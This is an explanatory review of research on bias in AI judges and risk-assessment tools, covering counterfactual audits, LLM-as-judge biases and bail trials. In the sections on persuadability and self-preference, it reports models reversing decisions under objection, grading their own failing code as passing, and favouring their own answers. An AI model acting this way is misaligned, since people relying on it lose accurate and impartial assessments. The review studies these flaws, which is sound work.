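If the norm is the law as written, the accident case supports the claim that a language model can be less biased than judges. In some versions of the case, the law required a cap, but many judges didn't apply it, and their mistakes tended to favor plaintiffs. GPT-5 made no such mistakes. The war crimes appeal similarly supports the claim that GPT-4o can be less influenced than judges by a defendant's character.

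The conclusion changes if the norm includes equity, the power to adjust a rule when it would produce an unjust result. In *Cyber-U* (2025), a column written with the law professor Nancy Rapoport, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that she and her colleagues have a limited ability to "do equity". Suppose that in one court this mostly helps debtors. A formalist model, which applies the rules and ignores equity, would then be biased by that norm, because it would consistently decide too harshly against debtors.

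Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social consequences. They add that GPT-4o behaved like the law students, so we should conclude that it is worse than the judges unless we think students are better judges than professionals.

The comparison with students does not show that ignoring a defendant's nationality is a sign of bad judging. Students would make worse judges for many reasons, including that they have never run a trial or had to assess a lying witness, but they could still be better at ignoring nationality. Similarly, new drivers may obey speed limits more carefully than experienced ones, but that does not make obeying speed limits a sign of bad driving.

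The argument for departing from rules is better, because rules sometimes give terrible results. If a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in to reach someone having a heart attack, fining the driver would follow the rule but be wrong. A judge who refuses to fine him isn't biased. She can explain her decision in public, and she would do the same for any other ambulance driver.

The judges' different treatment of the two generals is hard to defend in this way. A judge who thought Horvat's regret should count would have to write that a general who knowingly supplies war criminals is innocent if he is sorry afterwards. Regret might justify a shorter sentence, but the appeal was about guilt. None of the judges gave such a reason. An unstated reason is much harder to challenge on appeal, and a systematic departure that nobody is willing to state looks a lot like bias.

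The law was unclear. Both precedents were weak, so a judge could reasonably uphold or overturn either general's conviction, and no single decision in the experiment was clearly wrong. But this doesn't explain why the two generals fared so differently. A judge may choose either reading of the law, but her choice shouldn't depend on whether the defendant is a Croat or a Serb, or on whether she likes him. We can therefore find a bias here without knowing what aiding and abetting requires.

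The accident case is also some evidence against the view that judges depart from rules to do justice between the parties. If they did, we might expect them to depart more often when this helped the more sympathetic side, but they showed no sign of doing so. Perhaps they thought it unjust to cap any injured person's damages, sympathetic or not. That is a respectable moral view, but a legislature had considered the question and chosen the cap, and a judge who disagrees with it can say so while applying it. Norton says that when the law requires a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may then add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling binds her, or urge that court to reconsider.

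In some cases, a judge has no rule to follow. *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr that describes three kinds of such cases. Some are new, because technology has produced facts that the law wasn't written to cover. In others, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to settle whether the facts meet it. In the last kind, the judge has to weigh values that have no common measure. Alston and Lehr argue that no algorithm can reduce this work to computation. Whether or not they're right, a language model's perfect score on cases with a required answer is little evidence of how well it would decide cases without one.

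The human balance that Katz and Zamir measured isn't necessarily correct either. Suppose law and justice conflict in 100 cases, and judges follow the law in 70 of them on average. If they all make exceptions in the same 30 cases, they may be applying a shared idea of equity that a model ought to learn. If each judge makes exceptions in a different 30, whether a litigant gets one depends on who hears the case. The average is the same either way, so matching it wouldn't show that a model had learned equity.

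### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The war crimes appeal is a problem for the argument, often made by supporters of human judging, that judges must give reasons, which others can check. Taken at face value, the 45-point gap means that at least 45% of the judges would have decided differently if they had been given the other general. Yet the judges did not mention the general in their reasons. They may well have been sincere, since each saw only one general and couldn't notice how the other would have affected them.

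GPT-4o's stated reasons look more accurate by comparison. Its output described sympathy as irrelevant, and changing the defendant didn't change its decisions. But this shows only that its reasons were accurate about one fact in one case. Posner, quoted by the University of Chicago Law School, doubts that models' reasons are generally "the motivations for their actual decisions". NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that models acting as mock jurors have shown some of the same psychological biases as people, so we can't assume that sympathy wouldn't affect GPT-4o's decisions in other tasks.

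Well-written reasons aren't good evidence either. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that supporters of language models treat a persuasive opinion as proof of a principled process, when their experiments show that a computer can write persuasive legal prose without doing the legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, people rated how comprehensive the models' reasoning was in 60 answers. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model predicted the outcome correctly. But the raters barely agreed with one another, and ratings that noisy could hide a real relationship.

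Asking other models to check the reasons didn't solve the problem. Three AI raters in that study agreed with each other much more than the people did, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But their ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). AI reviewers could therefore agree that an opinion is thorough because they share habits.

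Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Courts require reasons partly in the hope that having to justify a result will make a judge reconsider it.

A vignette experiment is a better guide to what influenced a decision than the stated reasons are, and it is much easier to run on a model. This is because a judge who has decided General Horvat's appeal can't decide General Vuković's as if she had never seen the file, while a model can start afresh with each appeal, as many times as an auditor likes.

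## Testing whether irrelevant facts change an AI judge's decision

An auditor can test whether an irrelevant fact affects a language model's decision by changing that fact in the file and running the case again. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. It is a vignette experiment with a model in place of the judges, and it is cheap enough to run on thousands of files and dozens of facts.

### How to run the test

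The auditor starts by listing facts that shouldn't affect the decision under the governing law, such as a party's religion. She then takes a set of files, changes one of these facts in each, leaves the rest alone, and has the model decide both versions. She should also submit every original file a second time, because models often answer identical questions differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use the repeat to correct for this scatter:

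excess = share of decisions that change with the fact − share that change on a plain repeat

Suppose an auditor changes the tenant's nationality to foreign in 200 eviction files, and 30 of the model's decisions change. When she resubmits the original files unchanged, 18 decisions change. The difference is 12 decisions, or 6%, whereas without the second test she would have reported 15%. She also needs to know which way the decisions change. If 21 of the 30 go against the foreign tenants and nine go in their favor, the model is biased against them. If the changes split evenly, nationality makes the model less predictable but doesn't disadvantage foreigners on average.

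Including a change unlikely to provoke prejudice also helps, as a comparison. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", a new kind of AI that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. A note saying that an answer's author was, for example, a refugee or a Muslim changed 3% of a typical model's verdicts beyond its usual variation. A note saying the author was a software engineer changed 4%, so the models were apparently reacting to the extra sentence and not to the identity.

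To compare the model with human judges, the auditor needs a vignette experiment in which judges decide the same files. If the tenant's nationality shifts the model's decisions by 6 percentage points, the model is less biased about nationality than the judges only if their decisions shift by more than 6 points. The result may differ for other facts on her list.

### Proxies

A model can ignore a defendant's stated race and still react to a fact that correlates with it. For example, a model might add five months to the sentence of anyone from the north side of a city, where 80% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants live. Changing a defendant's stated race would not change the sentence, so the model would pass the test. But it would still add an average of three months more to Black defendants' sentences than to white defendants'.

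Dialect can work in the same way. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested language models by asking them to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American English, and more likely to suggest sentencing them to death. Training the models on human feedback didn't remove the prejudice and could even hide it. Those models are now old, but white judges behaved similarly in the experiments where disparities appeared only when the file hinted at race. Lukassen and colleagues warn that the identity notes in their own test are very different from the way identity shows in real documents, and that nobody should use the test to certify a model as fair.

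An auditor can test for proxies by rewriting a witness's statement in another dialect, or by changing a name, an address or a description of someone's hairstyle. But her list of proxies will never be complete, and some proxies are also relevant to the decision. For example, a defendant who lives 300 miles from the court may be more likely to miss a hearing. So she also has to compare average outcomes between groups, which requires choosing a fairness measure.

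### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a counterfactual test on 16 language models. They made 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 Chinese court judgments, varying 65 factors, from the defendant's wealth to whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where a factor might be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

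With the models at their least random setting, changing a factor altered the outcome in 15% to 18% of cases (the paper gives both figures). This probably overstates the factors' influence, because it doesn't subtract the changes that rerunning the same case unchanged would produce.

The evidence on direction is stronger. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model, of which about 10 would look significant at the 10% level by chance. For 14 of 15 models, more comparisons were significant than chance could plausibly explain. Where the defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences and defendants registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. Earlier research had found the same patterns in human courts. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one.

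The models that predicted real sentences most accurately were also the most biased, as we would expect if they had learned both sentencing and bias from court decisions. But some models changed their predictions based on sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they must have learned some of their biases elsewhere.

Some of these effects may not be biases. Changing the level of the court had one of the strongest effects, but higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so a model that reads "Intermediate People's Court" may infer that the crime was worse than the summary suggests. That inference would be reasonable for a real case file, but it is wrong here because the researchers changed only the court.

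A defendant would probably worry more about the models' accuracy. Their predictions were off by 65 months on average, and their average percentage error was 219%. A prediction that is too lenient can't be off by more than 100%, because a sentence can't be shorter than zero, so the models must often have been much too harsh.

When Hu and colleagues made the models more random, the decisions changed more often but fewer biases were statistically significant. Randomness makes a bias harder to detect without necessarily removing it, so an auditor should run a more random model more times before concluding that it's unbiased. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and larger ones have since replaced them, but in this sample the newer models weren't noticeably less biased than the older ones.

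### Prestige and sympathy for victims

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models' judgments with published results for people. It tested for halo effects, where one impressive trait affects an unrelated judgment, and for the "virtuous victim" effect, where people think someone is a better person because she has been wronged. In one scenario, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. What the classmate does should not affect judgments of the student's moral character.

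| What changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| The classmate broke the student's iPad | Student's character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| The employer sued for discrimination was prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | About 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The embezzler was a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
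| The defense's expert came from a state university, not the Ivy League | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |

On the whole, prestige swayed the models less than it swayed people, and victimhood swayed them more. The study is small, with 10 runs per prompt, and the human figures come from other experiments with different scenarios. Some of the effect of the employer's prestige may be sensible, because prestigious firms tend to pay well and damages often replace lost pay.

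Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, didn't rate a sexual assault victim who had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop lower than one who had never consented. But only two models rated both versions, and both gave the victim who had never consented the maximum score of 9. One of them had already given a 9 to a woman to whom nothing had happened. Scores this close to the top of the scale left little room for differences to show.

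A fairer comparison gives people and the model the same information. IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) describes such an experiment by the economists Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka, in which people and a model rated workers using imperfect but objective signs of performance. The model's ratings were much more accurate than the people's and, unlike theirs, did not change when they affected a worker's bonus. When the model rated chief executives on general impressions, it was as lenient as human managers usually are. It almost never used the lowest category, even when told to put 20% of the executives there. A court might therefore expect more from a model that calculates unpaid wages than from one that assesses a witness's character.

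### Naming the author's nationality

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on controversial topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under 10 descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the models had no information about the author, average agreement was above 90%.

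Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points, compared with less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

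These are ratings of political opinions, so they don't show how a model would treat a Chinese company in a contract dispute. They do show that a test without names can miss a bias that appears when the parties are identified, and real case files almost always identify them. The University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, suggests asking the model the same question with and without the source. An arbitrator could do this with the parties' nationalities, provided the governing law doesn't depend on them.

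### The better advocate and the order of arguments

The quality of a party's lawyer is harder to classify than nationality. A judge has to be open to good arguments, but shouldn't decide for whoever presents a case most skillfully. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocate matters in 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of varying ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges (some of them the same model with more or less time to reason) picked a winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if advocacy made no difference. For two advocates:

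persuadability = |first advocate's wins − second advocate's wins| / (2 × number of contests)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the judge's persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of contests, depending on the judge.

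We don't know how human judges would have scored, or what score would be ideal. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on only 100. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the AI judges were responding to something the graduates didn't value.

A judge swayed by an advocate's skill makes noisy but unbiased decisions if skill is spread evenly among litigants. If landlords can usually afford better lawyers than tenants, the same judge is biased toward landlords.

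The order of the arguments shouldn't affect the decision. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in contests between the strongest and weakest advocates, the winner changed in 11% of cases for the most consistent AI judge and 58% for the least consistent, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. A coin toss would have changed it in 50%. GPT-5-nano also had the lowest persuadability of all 20 judges, which could be mistaken for independence if we didn't know how random its decisions were.

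A model can also reverse a decision too easily when someone objects to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 11% of its decisions when it decided the cases again with arguments for the other side. It reversed 55% when it got the same arguments as a reply to its earlier decision. So if an arbitrator disputes a model's draft and the model reverses it, the reversal isn't strong evidence that the draft was wrong.

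### Models that grade other models' answers

Much of the research on biased AI judges is about models that grade other models' answers. Developers use these models because human graders are slow and expensive. The results also matter for courts, since a court might use one model to check another's draft, and a party might use a model to write its brief.

Early AI graders often favored an answer because of where it appeared. Lukassen and colleagues found that, beyond the usual variation in verdicts, swapping two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two older models, but at most 6% for five models from 2026. This progress may not carry over to hard legal cases. In the typed decision models, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. Appeals that divide human judges are mostly close calls, which may be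 why order still affected them so much.

The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 medical questions, and answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 models penalize padding. Both findings can be true because a longer answer may contain more useful information, which padding doesn't add.

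*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five somewhat older models and found a larger effect from formatting. Four of them chose an answer with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters did so 57% of the time on average. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were also biased by tone. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, which would explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying for people without lawyers, who are more likely to sound angry or afraid when they write to a court.

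### Preference for a model's own answers

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for confusing self-preference with answer quality. To separate them, Ansari and colleagues compare the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven models give it. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true preference is probably slightly smaller, about 1.07 places, because each of the other models also moves its own answer up, which pushes the answer being compared down.

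The models showed this preference in the main experiment even though they didn't know whose answers they were ranking. When the researchers revealed the names, the preference shrank slightly. The models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. A party could therefore gain an advantage by having the model that will decide the case write its brief, even if the brief doesn't say which model wrote it.

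Other studies differ on how general the preference is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favored their own output, nine were biased against it and three were neutral. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which writing style couldn't reveal the author, and the preference disappeared. But when choices were labeled, models gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whoever had made them.

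Strict criteria don't remove the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code passed specific tests, whose results a computer can check. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written it. It may have been repeating a misunderstanding, since a model that overlooks an error while writing code is likely to overlook it again while grading.

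### How well corrections work

A panel of models from five companies reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but didn't eliminate it. Asking a typed decision model in both orders and averaging its two probabilities removes position bias completely, but takes twice as many queries. A cruder method, which courts usually can't use, is to declare a tie whenever the two orders give different winners. This made all five of Soumik's models less accurate, by up to 11 percentage points, on a set of questions with one clearly better answer.

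Soumik got the best results by combining both orders with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring sheet. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human graders from 58% to 69.5%, but made no significant difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correction that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again on other models.

### Disagreement between models

Models' decisions can also differ because they reflect different views of the law. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to break a contract. In each case, the client had a better offer and could fully compensate the other party and still be better off. Some legal scholars think breaking the contract is acceptable in that situation, while others think the client should still keep the promise.

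GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All three correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would be profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the 96-point range. When told to act as the client's attorney, Opus advised a breach 24 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, but the models still disagreed.

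Advice to a client isn't a ruling, and a court would find a breach of contract whichever view it took. But judges sometimes have discretion over the remedy, such as whether to order someone to keep a promise or only to pay for breaking it. If the models' attitudes carried over to such decisions, whoever chose the model would partly decide the case.

### Shared mistakes and a single model for every court

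On other questions, different models make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts that caused errors in typed decision models also caused errors in the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. The four models in the Zurich study all agreed less with Chinese authors, although they came from companies in three countries.

A panel of models is less useful when its members make the same mistakes. If three models are each wrong in 20% of cases, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong in about 10%. If they are all wrong in the same cases, the majority will still be wrong in 20%, and their agreement will make the wrong decisions look more certain.

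If a court system uses a single model everywhere, that model's bias reaches every courtroom. Researchers call this reliance on one model monoculture. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule does most harm when many institutions share it, because it then shuts out the same people everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have shown mathematically that employers who all adopt the same hiring algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment.

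Their examples are about people who apply to many employers. A defendant usually faces one court at a time, so the harm from courts sharing a model would show most clearly on appeal. Suppose trial courts wrongly convict 100 people. An independent appeal court that recognizes 90% of such mistakes will free about 90 of them. If the appeal court instead gives the same file to the model the trial courts used, it may repeat every mistake and free none of them.

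If every court uses the same model, auditors can study it closely and correct a bias everywhere at once. But until they find the bias, every lawyer in the country can learn to exploit it. A court system could instead assign cases at random among several models so that no single bias affects everyone, but litigants would again have to hope for a favorable judge.

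## Checking what happens when judges receive a machine's advice

Most AI judges only advise a human judge, who makes the decision. Even if an auditor finds no bias in the advice, the decisions can be biased, because the human judge chooses when to follow it.

### How a neutral score can lead to unequal decisions

Suppose a risk score recommends jail for 300 defendants and release for 700 in each of two ethnic groups. The judge usually agrees with the score, but departs from it differently for the two groups.

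| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends jail | 300 | 300 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 90 | 30 |
| Score recommends release | 700 | 700 |
| Judge jails them anyway | 35 | 140 |
| Total jailed | 245 | 410 |

The judge follows the score in about 85% of cases, yet jails the second group far more often. An auditor who tested only the score would find nothing wrong. But the table doesn't show that the score did harm. If the same judge would have jailed 230 people in the first group and 430 in the second without it, the score narrowed the gap from 20 percentage points to 16.5. To find out what effect the score had, we need to compare her decisions in similar cases with and without it.

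A gap can also appear when no judge treats the groups differently. Suppose the score recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants, split between two judges who ignore race. One judge follows 90% of these recommendations and sees 80 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black ones. The other follows 50% and sees the remaining 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Together they release 82 white defendants and 58 Black ones.

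### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on real judges comes from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a court officer called a commissioner chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. It scored the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime from 1 to 6 and flagged a high risk of violence. Local rules turned these scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner was free to ignore.

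*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows that randomization reveals whether the advice reduced mistakes, even though we can't observe whether defendants given cash bail would have come to court on a signature bond. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with the tool and 1,000 without it, and commissioners grant 750 signature bonds in each set. Without the tool, 600 of the 750 defendants come to court and 150 don't. With it, 620 come and 130 don't. Because randomization makes the two sets of defendants alike, about the same number in each would come to court if everyone got a signature bond. With the tool, 20 more of these people got one, so 20 fewer got cash bail needlessly. In addition, 20 fewer people with signature bonds missed court. The tool therefore prevented 40 mistakes, which we can work out without knowing the total number of mistakes in either set.

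The real results were less encouraging. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Commissioners made the same choice as the tool 69.9% of the time when they didn't see its recommendation and 75.5% of the time when they did. The advice therefore had some influence, but it didn't significantly change the number of mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Overall, commissioners imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the tool.

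The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, so following it every time would have been harsher than what the commissioners did. The tool never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how it would have done. Even so, it would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioners did, especially on non-white defendants. Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the commissioners did better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they did better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as the crime. The tool wasn't clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

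The assessment doesn't use a defendant's sex, but it may have widened the gap between how judges treat men and women. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the assessment made judges' decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky. The assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences in those decisions.

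The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. But the share of all defendants who went on to face new charges or arrest was about the same, at 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

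Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The tool may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones well, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even perfect advice about bail couldn't have prevented much crime. Advice could still have spared harmless people from paying, but there was no sign that it did.

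The trial may understate the effect the tool would have in everyday use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that judges may respond more to recommendations when they see them in a larger share of cases. In Dane County, recommendations were shown in half the cases. Commissioners may also have learned from the tool and used what they learned in hearings without it, which would make decisions in the two sets of cases more alike.

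### The same tool in Utah

A sister trial in Utah had the opposite starting point. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses its 9,855 cases to illustrate a new statistical method. The tool recommended release without cash bail in about 65% of cases, but judges released only 18% of defendants on those terms when they didn't see the recommendation, and 24% when they did. Those who saw it were still much harsher than the tool and went against it in about half of all cases.

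The Public Safety Assessment was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but each place writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. The hearings differ too. Utah judges decided from paper files that included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and nothing from the defense, which may have made them stricter. A county considering the tool can't assume it will make decisions more lenient or harsher because it did so elsewhere.

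Whether the extra releases in Utah were an improvement depends on how much weight we give to the harm of cash bail. The more weight we give it, the better the decisions made with the tool look.

### Recommendations in Kentucky and Virginia

Trials like these are rare, so most research compares decisions before and after a court adopts a tool. Megan Stevenson did this for Kentucky in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail after the state required them to consult a risk score, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned toward their old habits.

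Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Kentucky judges were already seeing scores when the state began, in June 2011, to add a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants below a cutoff. For defendants near the cutoff, the recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's decision is easier to defend if it followed the official recommendation.

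In a 2023 draft, Albright also reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and this affected the racial groups differently, much as in the example of the two judges above. A later abstract omits this finding, so I give it less weight than the main result.

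There is some evidence from elections that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed. A judge's reliance on a tool can therefore depend on public scrutiny, even when the tool's accuracy stays the same.

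In Virginia, judges receive a risk score at sentencing that is meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the score's advice and that its influence declined over time. A defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict the departures. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones. Race may partly stand in for facts missing from the records, but this is the pattern we would expect if judges were reintroducing a bias that the score had left out.

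### Judges who improve on the algorithm

An override can also correct the algorithm, as when a judge knows a relevant fact that the formula ignores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how often this happens in bail decisions. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most were no better than chance at choosing which cases to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

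Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for 400 people, 40% of whom would miss court if released. A judge releases 100 of them because they seem reliable. If 40 of the 100 miss court, she did no better than chance, since choosing 100 people at random would be expected to give the same result. If only 20 do, she noticed something useful about the people she released.

To find out what the better judges had noticed, the researchers added details from case reports to a model of their decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the details helped predict what these judges did. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though such an address didn't predict misconduct particularly well. Only about six of the study's 62 judges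 were in the successful tenth, so it would be risky to base a training course on their habits.

Still, the finding makes it hard to defend a single rule for every judge. Forbidding overrides would improve most judges' decisions in that city but worsen those of the best judges. A court could allow overrides only by judges with a good record of them, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

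### What the reviews found

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies of courts and agencies that adopted risk tools, covering about 1.4 million people. Adoption was associated with 37% lower odds of detention or another restrictive placement and 15% lower odds of reoffending. If half of a court's defendants were in such placements beforehand, a 37% drop in the odds would reduce that share to about 39%. A 15% drop in the odds of reoffending would reduce a rate of 30% to about 27%.

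Neither result was significant once the team removed studies with a high risk of bias. A state that adopts a risk tool is often trying to reduce its prison population in other ways too, so before-and-after comparisons are easy to misread. The team rated the evidence as weak and found too little research to say how the tools affect racial disparities.

Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles on that question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the review found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but also few good studies. Poor studies that find no difference can't rule one out, so the Dane County trial is probably better evidence on racial effects than the rest of these articles combined, even though it covers only one county.

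### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. This weakens a common defence of advisory AI, that the judge and the machine will correct each other's mistakes. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either partner alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

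A likely reason is that people who are less accurate than the AI rarely choose well enough which answers to overrule. As with broken legs, overruling a yes-or-no answer helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases.

Experiments on predicting crime fit this pattern. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who got an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. In another, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. The Dane County results fit less well. The commissioners did better than the tool, so the meta-analysis would lead us to expect some gain from combining them, but none appeared.

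### Language models as assistants

Tests of language models in courts have only recently begun. The test closest to legal decision-making concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant never responds. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, and court attorneys have about four minutes per claim to check that it meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

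*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 judgments that a court had granted to companies that buy old debts. The court should have refused the claim in 4% of them and awarded less in 10%. In a random sample of about 90 requests for judgment, the court rejected none for failing the requirements that the audit checked, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. These mistakes probably come from haste rather than sympathy for debt buyers, but they still amount to a bias because they all favor the company.

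The team then built an assistant that checks seven requirements and supports each recommendation with a quotation or table from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. On average, students with the assistant judged requirements correctly about 5 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time on each. They caught 17 of the 18 claims that asked for too much money, whereas students without it caught 11. They also wrongly rejected fewer valid claims, so the assistant didn't just make them stricter with debt buyers.

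For six of the seven requirements, the students and the assistant together were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the result is better than the meta-analysis would predict, since the assistant alone was also more accurate than the students alone. The quotations may explain this, because a student who reads that the last payment was in December 2022 can click through to the page and check. Students accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have avoided on their own, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

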